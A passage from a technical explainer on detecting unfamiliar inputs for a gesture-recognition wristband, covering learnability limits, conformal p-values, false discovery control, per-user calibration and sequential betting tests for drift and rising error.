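in every situation in the set. The average is over random training samples. A situation consists of a distribution of known inputs, a distribution of unknown ones and the share of each. The definition doesn't require perfect detection. It only requires the algorithm to approach the best possible rule as it receives more data.

### When known and unknown signals overlap

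Imagine a band that measures only total muscle activity. Known gestures give values spread evenly from 0 to 2, and unknown movements give values spread evenly from 1 to 3. The band should accept values below 1 and reject values above 2. Between 1 and 2, the right choice depends on how common unknown movements are:

| Share of unknown movements | Error if the band accepts values from 1 to 2 | Error if it rejects them |
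|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 45% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The volunteers' recordings contain only known gestures, so they look the same in both situations. Accepting half of the values between 1 and 2 gives an error of 25% in each situation, 20 percentage points above the best possible. Every other rule is further from the best possible error in at least one situation. Recording more volunteers would not help. Fang and colleagues prove that such an overlap makes detection unlearnable when the permitted rules include one that makes no errors on known inputs and another that makes none on unknown inputs. In this example, always accepting and always rejecting are two such rules.

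AUROC does not depend on the share of unknown inputs, but overlap between known and unknown inputs limits it too. Suppose known gestures produce two signals, A and B, equally often, while one unknown movement always produces A and another always produces B. A score that ranks A as less familiar than B has an AUROC of 75% for the first movement and 25% for the second. Reversing the ranking swaps the figures, and giving both signals the same score yields 50% for each. The best feature directions on ImageNet changed with the collection of unknown images for a similar reason.

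Detection can be impossible to learn even when known and unknown signals never overlap. For example, known gestures might produce any value between 0 and 1 except those in one tiny gap, while an unknown movement always produces a value in that gap. A million recordings of known gestures would still leave about a million small gaps between the recorded values, and nobody could tell from the recordings which gap belongs to the unknown movement. A detector that accepts values in all the gaps would miss the unknown movement, while one that rejects them all would also reject nearly every new example of a known gesture.

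Fang and colleagues prove an impossibility result of this kind for rules of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri extend it to rules of any complexity in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a set of rules simple enough for ordinary supervised learning contains a perfect rule.

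### Conditions that make detection possible

Detection is learnable when the range of possible situations is narrow enough. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard neural networks and signals that never overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Every digital sensor meets this condition, but the result has little practical use. A band with sixteen channels and 4,096 levels per channel has about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible readings at any instant, so no manufacturer could record more than a tiny fraction of them.

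A more useful condition is that every unknown input lies more than some distance τ from all known ones. If the inputs also lie in a bounded region, nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result as the training data grow. For a limited list of possible known distributions, detection requires a single rule that comes close to the lowest possible error both on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might occur. The overlap example does not meet this requirement, because no rule is nearly perfect on both the known gestures and the unknown movements.

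### Letting the amount of data depend on the case

Fang and colleagues' definition requires the same limit ε(n) in every situation, so a developer could work out in advance how many recordings are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. They also study non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm may collect more data when the known distribution turns out to be more complicated.

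The difference is clearest when every known signal is more than τ from every unknown one. The algorithm accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training recording, so it never accepts an unknown input. Its only errors are false alarms on known inputs that lie more than τ from every recording, and these become rarer as recordings accumulate.

If the known signals are spread evenly over k separate patches, each no wider than τ, then after n recordings the chance that a new known signal falls in a patch without a recording is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. Getting this below 5% takes about 300 recordings for 100 patches and about 30,000 for 10,000 patches. No fixed number of recordings is enough for every k. But a developer can keep recording until few new examples of known gestures fall outside the accepted region, which doesn't require any examples of unknown movements.

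| What the developer assumes | Can enough data be collected in each case? | Can one amount of data cover every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the known inputs fit in a region of known size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | Only if the known inputs fit in a region of known size |
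| They never overlap, and anything between two known inputs is also known | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| As above, and known inputs have a density, so they cannot pile up on the edge of their region | Yes | No |

Smoothness helps because the density of unknown inputs is zero wherever known inputs occur. If that density can rise only gradually, few unknown inputs can lie close to a known one. The assumption about points between known inputs seems unrealistic for a gesture band, since a signal halfway between a fist and a pinch may belong to an untrained gesture.

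### Which claims about a detector survive?

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data have helpful properties and because benchmarks do not pick the worst possible unknown inputs for each detector. They acknowledge that their results do not explain this success in general. Detectors do not always work well, however. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials. Even with the best detector of each type chosen separately for each of 264 settings, the average AUROC was below 55.4%. Withholding the predictions with the highest unfamiliarity scores removed some of the worst ones, but closed only 14% to 37% of the gap between withholding at random and withholding the worst predictions first.

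A sound test can still show that a detector is useful on the kinds of shift tested. The theorems do not contradict this, because a score that measures the wrong quantity can still be closely related to the right one. A maker could truthfully say that a band rejected 90% of recorded kitchen movements by 50 held-out users while rejecting 5% of their known gestures, but the 90% figure may not hold for gardening. Detectors that had done well on unknown plants showed the same limit on the harder photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected.

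A guarantee for a restricted class of shifts is also still possible, but it holds only if its assumptions do. One such assumption is that every unknown movement is at least a distance τ from every known gesture. The maker can test this by recording more unknown movements. A single one within τ of a known gesture would disprove the assumption, but no number of recordings can confirm it.

New wearers make the assumption harder to satisfy. The theorems treat known inputs as coming from the same distribution as the training data, so the volunteers have to be representative of the buyers. In Meta's recordings, one gesture varied so much between people that a τ large enough to accept a new person's fist might also accept an unknown movement, unless the maker has recorded enough people to use a smaller τ.

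Detection cannot be guaranteed for every shift. The overlap example alone proves this, whatever the network, the score or the number of volunteers. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different algorithms for different situations instead of expecting one to work everywhere.

Even with unlabelled data collected after the band goes on sale, no score can detect every unfamiliar input. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) considers a detector that resets its threshold as scores rise during use. The rise could mean that known inputs have changed, or that unknown inputs resembling the rarest known ones have arrived. Both changes can produce exactly the same unlabelled data.

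If the first explanation is true, a 5% false-alarm rate means flagging 5% of all windows. If the second is true and unknown movements make up 10% of windows, catching them all at the same false-alarm rate would mean flagging 14.5%. A threshold that keeps false alarms at 5% under the first explanation can therefore catch only about a third of the unknown movements under the second.

These impossibility results apply to limiting both false alarms and misses at once. Limiting false alarms alone is easier, because recordings of known gestures show how often such gestures exceed a given score.

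## Setting a threshold with a known false-alarm rate

To limit false alarms, developers usually compute unfamiliarity scores for validation inputs from known classes and choose the threshold that accepts 95% of them.

This threshold flags 5% of the validation inputs, but it tends to flag more than 5% of new ones. Suppose a maker has 20 validation scores and sets the threshold just above the 19th-lowest, so that the band flags one window in 20. If a new window comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks among the combined scores. The band flags the window if its score ranks in the top two, so the false-alarm probability is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 validation scores, a threshold that flags 50 of them gives a false-alarm probability of 51/1,001, or 5.1%.

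However many validation inputs there are, the 95% figure does not measure how many unknown movements the band will accept. If the validation windows come from the same volunteers as the training data, the figure also applies only to those volunteers, not to a buyer.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value removes the small-sample error. The maker keeps back n windows of known gestures as a calibration set, which plays no part in training, and computes their scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare each new input's score with the calibration scores. When a higher score means less familiar, the p-value is

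p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

The band flags the window if p is at most α, the highest false-alarm probability the maker will allow. If two of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p = (1 + 2)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. The band would flag this window at α = 5% but accept it at α = 1%. For α = 5%, the band needs to store only the fifth-highest calibration score, because p is at most 5% exactly when the new score exceeds it.

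The proof that false alarms stay below α needs only the ranks of the scores:

1. Suppose the new window shows a known gesture and the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, so that reordering them does not change their joint distribution.
2. Rank the scores from highest to lowest, breaking ties at random. The new score then has the same probability, 1/(n + 1), of taking each rank.
3. If the new score has rank r, at least r − 1 calibration scores are as high or higher, so p is at least r/(n + 1).
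4. A false alarm therefore requires r to be at most α(n + 1). No more than α(n + 1) ranks meet this condition, and each has probability 1/(n + 1), so the total probability is at most α.

The argument works for any network and any score, provided the developer fixes both before using the calibration set. Training windows would be a poor substitute for calibration windows, because they often score as more familiar than new windows do. A threshold set on them would then cause the band to raise too many false alarms.

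### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not cover misses. A random score would satisfy the proof's assumptions, but at α = 5% it would miss 95% of unknown movements. The value p is also not the probability that a window is familiar.

The limit also applies to an average over inputs. A band that recognises five equally common gestures could flag a quarter of all pinches and none of the other four gestures, and still have a false-alarm rate of 5%.

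The nominal 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets, but a maker usually has only one. If the 99 calibration scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the maker uses it. If the scores are independent and have no ties, the true false-alarm rate is between about 2% and 9% for nine calibration sets in ten. With 999 scores, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

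A stricter threshold protects against an unlucky calibration set. If the band flags only windows that score above the second-highest of the 99 calibration scores, its true false-alarm rate will be at most 5% for about 96% of calibration sets. However, this threshold lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2% and makes the band miss more unknown movements. Bates and colleagues give adjusted p-values that provide this kind of protection at every α at once.

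### Testing many windows at once

A maker might also examine a day's recordings together, for example to choose windows for an engineer to inspect. If ten of 1,000 windows contain unknown movements, testing each window at α = 5% would produce about 50 false alarms. Even if the test also caught all ten, about five of every six alarms would be false.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it at or below a chosen level α. It sorts the p-values of all m windows from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k windows with the smallest p-values.

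With ten windows and α = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.20. The second is above its limit of 0.02, but the third meets its limit of 0.03, so the procedure flags the three windows with the smallest p-values.

All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so they are not independent. When the calibration scores are low by chance, the p-values of all the new inputs tend to be small (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average, provided the familiar inputs and the calibration data are drawn independently from the same distribution.

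Other standard methods also fail, including Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5%. Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition*, developed combined tests that account for the shared calibration set. These tests check whether outliers make up more than a tolerated share of a batch, which a hospital might want to know before buying X-ray images from another hospital.

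### Why valid tests can find almost nothing

Controlling the false discovery rate does not ensure useful detection, because a procedure that never flags anything has a rate of zero. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) measures how many anomalies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds. With 1,000 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. For 1,000 new windows and α = 10%, the limit for the kth smallest p-value is 0.0001k, which is below 1/1,001 until k reaches 10, so the procedure flags either no windows or at least 10.

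If only five windows contain unknown movements, even a perfect score detects only 3.1% of them on average, because it succeeds only when enough ordinary windows also have very small p-values by chance. With ten such windows, the same score detects all of them. A maker can also detect all five by increasing the calibration set to 1,999 scores.

Real scores overlap, and AUROC is then a poor guide to performance. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores with the same AUROC of 90%, using 1,000 calibration scores and batches of 1,000 inputs, 5% of them anomalies. One score found 0.02% of the anomalies and the other 49.5%. What matters is how many anomalies score higher than nearly all normal inputs, because only those receive small enough p-values. The same pattern appeared in tests on public datasets with 2,000 calibration scores and batches of 100 inputs, five of them anomalies:

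| Dataset | AUROC | Anomalies scoring above 99.5% of normal inputs | Anomalies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 99.8 | 97.8 | 95.8 |
| Pendigits | 97.0 | 20.6 | 4.2 |
| Satellite | 86.7 | 42.3 | 33.5 |
| Magic Gamma | 77.9 | 21.2 | 13.4 |

*All figures in percent, for the detector with the highest AUROC on each dataset.*

None of these datasets contains gestures, but the same discrepancy can arise with any score, including those that gesture researchers rate by AUROC.

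Whether a window is flagged also depends on the other windows in its batch. In a simulation with one anomaly per batch, the chance of finding it fell from 74.5% in a batch of 25 to 44.7% in a batch of 250, although its score and p-value stayed the same. This dependence may be acceptable when an engineer reviews a day's recordings. A band that has to respond to a gesture immediately has no complete batch to examine, so it would normally use a fixed α for each window.

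Guarding against an unlucky calibration set makes anomalies even harder to detect. In another simulation with 1,000 calibration scores, the ordinary procedure detected 55.7% of anomalies, but its false discovery rate exceeded the 10% target for 31% of calibration sets. An adjustment designed to keep the rate within the target for at least 90% of sets reduced detection to 0.1%. With 5,000 scores, the procedure detected 48.1% of anomalies with the adjustment and 60.8% without it.

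The maker must also choose α in advance. An engineer who sees few alarms at 5% and then tries 10% loses the guarantee. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) address this in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* by calculating an upper bound on the share of alarms in the actual batch that are false. The bound holds at every threshold at once with a chosen probability, so the engineer can compare thresholds before picking one.

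### Pooling windows does not protect a new person

More calibration scores help only if they are exchangeable with the new score. If a maker records 500 windows from each of 20 held-out users and pools all 10,000, the smallest possible p-value falls to 1/10,001, which appears to allow very strict false-alarm limits.

However, windows from one person resemble each other, so their scores tend to be close. A new buyer has no other windows in the pool, so swapping the buyer's score with a volunteer's would change which scores tend to be close together. The joint distribution therefore depends on the order of the scores, and the proof no longer applies.

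Suppose, as an extreme case, that all of a person's windows receive the same score, but the score differs between people. The pool then contains only 20 distinct values, each repeated 500 times. A new buyer has one chance in 21 of scoring higher than all 20 volunteers, in which case every gesture the buyer makes has p = 1/10,001 and the band flags it. With α set to 1%, the false-alarm probability is therefore 1/21, or 4.8%, and recording 5,000 windows from each volunteer would not change it.

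Real scores also vary within a person, so the error would normally be smaller. It probably would not disappear, because in Meta's recordings, muscle signals for the same gesture were more alike within one person's sessions than between people. Successive windows can also share part of the same signal. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that such dependence over time violates the symmetry that ordinary conformal p-values require, so the p-values can be unreliable even when all the data come from one person.

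### One score from each person

A simple fix is to choose one window at random from each of the 20 volunteers and calculate the p-value from those 20 scores. If the buyer comes from the same population as the volunteers, and the band tests one randomly chosen window from the buyer, the 21 scores are exchangeable. The volunteers' data must be kept out of training, because training on it would make their gestures look more familiar than a buyer's.

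The 10,000 windows now provide only 20 calibration scores, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. At α = 5%, the band can flag a window only if that window scores higher than all 20. At α = 1%, it cannot flag any window. A 1% limit requires at least 99 people, and a 0.1% limit requires at least 999. The lower limits matter because a 5% false-alarm rate means rejecting one valid command in 20, which many wearers would find irritating.

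The threshold can also change depending on which windows are drawn. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) found that repeating the draw makes prediction intervals more reproducible. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) connects repeated draws to hierarchical conformal prediction, which uses all the windows and treats each person as a group. Neither approach increases the number of people in the data.

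Another option is to make the p-value partly random so that it can take any value between 0 and 1, as Deng and Fu (2026) study in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*. If a new score exceeds all 20 calibration scores, the software draws p at random between 0 and 1/21 instead of always using 1/21. The false-alarm rate then equals α exactly, even at α = 1%. But at that α, a window that scored higher than all 20 people's would have only a 21% chance of triggering an alarm, however far above them it scored.

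In one of Deng and Fu's simulations with 50 calibration scores and α = 5%, randomisation raised the detection rate from 37.1% to 41.9%, close to the 44.1% achievable with the true distribution of normal scores. They still conclude that randomisation generally cannot replace more calibration data, because it adds no information about how high normal scores can be.

Even with hundreds of people, the false-alarm limit is still an average over buyers. A 5% rate could mean that the band flags one gesture in 20 for every buyer, or that it flags every gesture for one buyer in 20 and none for the others.

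### Weighting the calibration scores

Sometimes a maker knows how buyers' inputs will differ from the calibration data. Suppose volunteers made two-thirds of their gestures with the forearm resting on a table and one-third with it raised, while buyers do the reverse. If the signals within each posture are otherwise the same, the maker can give each calibration window a weight:

w(x) = density of x among buyers' known gestures / density of x among the calibration windows

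Table windows receive a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5, and raised-arm windows a weight of 2. The weighted p-value replaces each count with a sum of weights:

p = (w(x) + total weight of calibration windows scoring at least as high) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration windows)

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary formula. In the example with 99 calibration scores, suppose 66 windows come from the table posture and 33 from the raised one, giving a total weight of 99. Each raised-arm window has weight 2. If two calibration windows, both raised-arm, score higher than a new raised-arm window, the new window has p = (2 + 4)/(2 + 99) = 0.059, compared with 0.03 without weights. At α = 5%, the band would accept a gesture it would otherwise have rejected, because high scores from raised arms will be more common among buyers than among volunteers.

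If the weights are correct and the windows are independent, the false-alarm limit holds for buyers' known gestures as a whole. But weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set, from 99 windows to 66 by a common measure (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares). It also raises the smallest possible p-value for a raised-arm window from 1% to 2%.

Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated a larger shift, in which the calibration and new distributions shared half their probability. With the exact weights and 1,000 calibration scores, a method designed for weighted p-values found 23.2% of anomalies. Taking the calibration data directly from the new distribution raised this to 55.9%.

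The weights for a new user are unknown when the band is first switched on, because estimating them requires data from that person. The band could later estimate them from unlabelled recordings, but a frequent unknown movement, such as reaching for a cup, could then come to count as normal for that person.

Drug design is an easier setting. In *CONFHIT*, Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026) estimate the weights by comparing molecules from past experiments with new ones from a generative model, which can supply as many as they need. They still emphasise that the method depends on the quality of the estimate.

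Errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee. For tests of many inputs, Hennhöfer and Preisach report a bound that grows roughly with the square of the largest error. If the weights can be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a 10% target becomes an upper limit of about 22.5%.

Weighting also cannot help if a buyer's anatomy produces signals that none of the volunteers produced, because there are no calibration windows to give more weight to. When one person's pinch looks like another person's fist, a weighted threshold can still limit false alarms, but it does not prevent wrong commands.

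### XentricAI's thresholds for individual users

The maker can avoid estimating weights by asking the buyer for calibration gestures and comparing the buyer's later gestures with those. XentricAI, the radar gesture system from *Complying with the EU AI Act*, works this way. Its 60 GHz radar tracks the hand's distance, speed, horizontal and vertical angles, and signal strength. A small neural network uses these five measurements to recognise four swipes and a push.

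The researchers trained a variational autoencoder on 6,000 ordinary gestures from six people and used its reconstruction error as the unfamiliarity score. In the anomaly tests, each user supplied ten examples of each of the five gestures. The system adapted the recogniser with these examples, then set that user's threshold at the 90th percentile of the examples' reconstruction errors.

The rank argument gives a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. With five of 50 calibration gestures above the threshold, an exchangeable new gesture has a probability of 6/51, or about 12%, of exceeding it. A formal conformal threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate would be slightly higher.

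The researchers tested the system on the 24,000 fast, slow and wrist-only gestures, 1,000 of each kind from each of eight people. Fast gestures lasted about 0.1 seconds and slow ones 3 seconds, compared with an average of 0.3 seconds for ordinary gestures. The paper gives the number of ordinary gestures in the dataset as 31,000 in the introduction but 25,000 in the description of the data.

XentricAI originally flagged a gesture if the recogniser's output was intermittent or switched between classes. These rules caught 57.60% of the gestures that the recogniser misread or failed to detect. Adding the autoencoder with user-specific thresholds raised the figure to 69.10%. The paper describes this as 11.50% more anomalies, but the increase is 11.50 percentage points, or about 20%.

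This comparison measures the combined benefit of the autoencoder and the personal thresholds, so it does not show whether personal thresholds work better than one threshold for everyone. The figure also counts only correct flags and does not measure how many ordinary gestures the system rejected. At least two of the eight people must also have supplied training data for the autoencoder, because the dataset contains only twelve people.

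All the test gestures were known swipes and pushes, so the test concerns covariate shift and does not measure how well XentricAI would reject an unknown movement such as reaching for a cup. A personal threshold could help someone who always gestures slowly, because that person's calibration set would include slow gestures, which would no longer count as unusual.

The threshold remains reliable only while later gestures resemble the calibration gestures. People may move more carefully when following prompts than when using the device at home a week later. Muscle signals can also change between sessions, as they did in the two-day study of seven grasps. If these changes raise unfamiliarity scores, a threshold set in the first session will cause more false alarms in the next.

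## Detecting change and rising error during use

A conformal threshold limits the false-alarm rate for a single window, but a wristband may run for months. Its maker will want to know whether the signals have changed and whether the band is making more mistakes. Repeating a test designed to run once is not a reliable way to find out either.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

Suppose the band tests every minute whether its latest scores differ from earlier ones, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarm in n minutes is 0.95ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 14 minutes and reaches 95% within an hour.

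False alarms from repeated testing build up more slowly when each test uses all the data so far instead of only the last minute's, because successive tests share most of their data, but they still build up. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated up to 1,000 tosses of a biased coin and calculated an ordinary lower bound on the chance of heads, designed to be wrong in at most 10% of runs. The bound met this limit when they checked it once per run, but when they checked it continuously, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at some point soon passed 10%.

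The maker could divide the 5% among the checks, allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. But the twentieth check would have a false-alarm limit of about one in 21 million, so only an enormous change would trigger it. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried shares that shrink more slowly. This worked better, but a bound based on betting was tighter at every sample size they considered.

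### Betting that something has changed

A hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the signals have changed. Before each window, the gambler chooses a payoff function f(p) with an area of 1 under its curve between 0 and 1. The band then computes the window's conformal p-value and multiplies the gambler's wealth by f(p). If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the average payoff is 1 and the game is fair.

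One possible bet is f(p) = 0.5/√p, which makes money only when p is below 0.25. Three unusual windows in a row might give the following results:

| p-value | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 31.25 |

The band raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable probability of ever raising a false alarm. For δ = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the third window triggers the alarm.

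The limit works because nobody can expect to profit from a fair game. If wealth had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler who stopped at that point would finish with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit on average. That is impossible in a fair game that starts with 1 unit. This result, called Ville's inequality, covers all times, so the band can check after every window for as long as the wearer keeps it, and the total false-alarm probability stays at or below 5%. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

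The argument needs p-values that stay uniform whatever came before. P-values from one fixed calibration set do not qualify, because an unlucky set makes them all too small. The band can instead rank each score among all the scores so far:

p = (number of earlier scores above the new one + V) / t

Here t is the number of scores including the new one, V is a random number between 0 and 1, and no two scores are equal. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform.

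A wearer's ordinary activities can violate exchangeability even when the band works perfectly. For example, someone who types all morning and cooks all afternoon will produce different scores in the afternoon. Overlapping windows also violate the assumption. The maker could reduce the resulting false alarms by using windows that don't overlap and comparing only those that the band classified as the same gesture.

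### Why detection takes time

With the bet 0.5/√p, a window with a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.24. If every window after a change had that p-value, a gambler starting with one unit would reach the alarm threshold of 20 in four windows. However, the gambler will usually have lost money before the change, because an ordinary window typically multiplies wealth by about 0.82. After 100 ordinary windows, only about four billionths of a unit would remain, and the alarm would take 28 windows after the change instead of four.

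In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) avoids most of this loss by holding money back for later bets. A new bet starts at every step t with a stake of 1/(t(t + 1)), and the stakes add up to one unit over unlimited time. In the example, the bet starting at window 101 has a stake of 1/10,302, so the alarm comes within 16 windows of the change. Later changes still take longer to detect because the new stakes keep shrinking.

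The evidence also weakens over time, because the band ranks each new score against a record that comes to include scores from after the change. Suppose the band slides round the arm after 100 windows and every later score is higher than all the earlier ones. The first score after the slip has a p-value below 0.01. Once the record contains 100 scores from the displaced band, new p-values range up to about 0.5. After 900, they range up to about 0.9, which is nearly the full range expected if the band had not moved.

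With the bet 0.5/√p, wealth tends to grow only while the displaced band makes up less than about 68% of the record, which in this example is about the first 210 windows. A change this extreme would trigger the alarm long before then. After a slight change, wealth might peak below 20 and then decline, and the band would probably never trigger the alarm.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values*, prove that under mild conditions the p-values stay non-uniform if a fixed fraction of the record comes from before the change. That fraction shrinks towards zero as the system stays in use, so the signal can still fade. Comparing every new window with a fixed set of early scores would preserve the signal, but the p-values would no longer be independent because they would again share one reference sample.

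Farran tested a betting monitor on a model that predicts a number with a range of uncertainty. The monitor measures where each true outcome falls within the predicted range, so it needs the outcomes. It learns its bets from past p-values. The test used 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it.

| Monitor | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, sudden change | Delay, gradual change | Delay, change that spreads in stages |
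|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farran's betting monitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| Page–Hinkley | 99.6% | 1 | 6 | 70 |

*Delays are average numbers of observations, counting only streams in which the monitor detected the change.*

The betting monitor detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. ADWIN, an older method that compares recent and earlier averages, did the same and was faster. However, its low false-alarm rate applies only to streams of this length, and it has no guaranteed limit on false alarms over unlimited use. With its default settings, Page–Hinkley, another established method, raised a false alarm in nearly every stream.

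After an alarm, Farran's method also estimates when the change began. For sudden changes, the estimate was off by 1.2 observations on average. On a wristband, this estimate could show whether the change began when the wearer last put the band on.

### Testing for harmful change

A betting test on unfamiliarity scores responds to any persistent change, including one that causes no mistakes. Farran's monitor can raise an alarm when a model's predicted probabilities become more accurate. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test the error rate. Their method needs correct labels for some inputs, but the labels can arrive late or in batches.

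The test compares the model's original risk with its running risk, which is the average expected error over all the labelled inputs since deployment. Neither is known exactly. The maker calculates an upper bound U on the original risk from labelled calibration examples, and updates a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk as labels arrive. With a tolerance ε for small increases, the alarm condition is

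Lₜ > U + ε

If the running risk has never exceeded the original risk by more than ε, a false alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong. If the maker allows a 2.5% probability that U is too low and a 2.5% probability that Lₜ is ever too high, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. This holds even if the signals keep drifting, provided the labelled inputs are independent.

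Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper bound for losses between 0 and 1. It adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate. For 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.025, the margin is

√(ln 40 / 2,000) = 0.043

or 4.3 percentage points. If the band misread 80 of the 1,000 gestures, U is 12.3%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm requires Lₜ to exceed 17.3%.

This limit is far above the observed 8%, so moderate increases take a long time to confirm. Suppose the maker also uses Hoeffding's inequality for the lower bound and checks it only once. Confirming the increase then takes about 115 labelled gestures if the band now misreads 30% of gestures, and about 2,520 if it misreads 20%. A bound that holds at every moment generally needs more labelled gestures.

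Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare, because it does not account for how little the losses vary. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, bounds that account for this had a margin of about 2.5 points with 1,000 examples. That margin would reduce the 2,520 gestures in the wristband example to about 910. Both kinds of bound assume that the calibration examples are independent, but 1,000 gestures from ten volunteers are not.

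In an experiment on handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set the tolerance at ten points and altered the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently harmed the network's performance, although to a person this alteration looks the least harmful. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs. The model gave a list of possible labels for each photograph, and only the thickest fog consistently made it leave out the correct label too often. A test for any change could also have flagged the thinner fog.

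### Running error and current error

The running risk averages errors over all labelled gestures so far, so it rises slowly when the error rate jumps. Suppose the band misreads 8% of the first 1,000 labelled gestures and then suddenly starts misreading 30%. Even if the maker knew the running risk exactly, it would take another 732 gestures to pass 17.3%.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test whether the current error rate has exceeded a fixed limit at any time. They bet on the labelled results directly. For each result, wealth is multiplied by

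1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, ε is now the highest acceptable error rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. With ε = 10% and λ = 2, each mistake multiplies wealth by 2.8 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. At 30%, wealth typically grows by about 16% per gesture and reaches 20 after about 20 labelled gestures.

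A long period of low error still delays detection. Timans and colleagues choose λ from past results and set it to zero while the average error is below the limit. This avoids losing money, but after a late change the average has to rise to the limit before betting starts. Calculating λ from only the most recent results shortens the delay but increases the risk of reacting to chance variation.

One study used a betting test to monitor detectors of unfamiliar images, counting both the detectors' false alarms and their misses as errors. The network was trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, and the researchers gradually increased the share of house-number photographs in its input. Comparing the running error directly with the error limit raised too many false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms within its 10% limit but took longer to react. It also needs a true label at every step,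 which is rarely available on a gesture-recognition wristband.

### Monitoring without labels

Without labels, the maker can use a sign of likely mistakes, such as low confidence. The error rate is then related to the share of windows that the monitor flags:

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but correct + share wrong but not flagged

During use, the share of windows that the monitor flags is visible, but the error rate is not. Suppose that on labelled calibration data the monitor flags 10% of all windows, made up of 6% that the band misreads and 4% that it reads correctly. If the monitor later flags 30% of windows, and those flagged but read correctly are still at most 4% of all windows, then the band must be misreading at least 26%.

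In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model to estimate the size of the first model's error on each input, and flag inputs whose estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimates can be crude because they only need to separate large errors from small ones.

| Test | Monitor | Harmful changes detected | Share of alarms that were false |
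|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial changes in four datasets | Share of inputs flagged | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial changes in four datasets | Average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| US census, other states and years | Share of inputs flagged | 48% | 1.9% |
| US census, other states and years | Average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

The census models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Amoukou and colleagues trained each model on one state's data from 2014, then tested it on other states and on years up to 2018. Their monitor missed about half of the harmful changes. With the tolerance set to zero, any rise in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed changes may have been small.

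*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses one minus the largest class probability instead of a second model. It also relaxes the assumption by allowing the share of inputs that are flagged but correct to rise, provided the rise is no larger than the share of mistakes that the monitor fails to flag. The error rate in the example is then still at least 26%.

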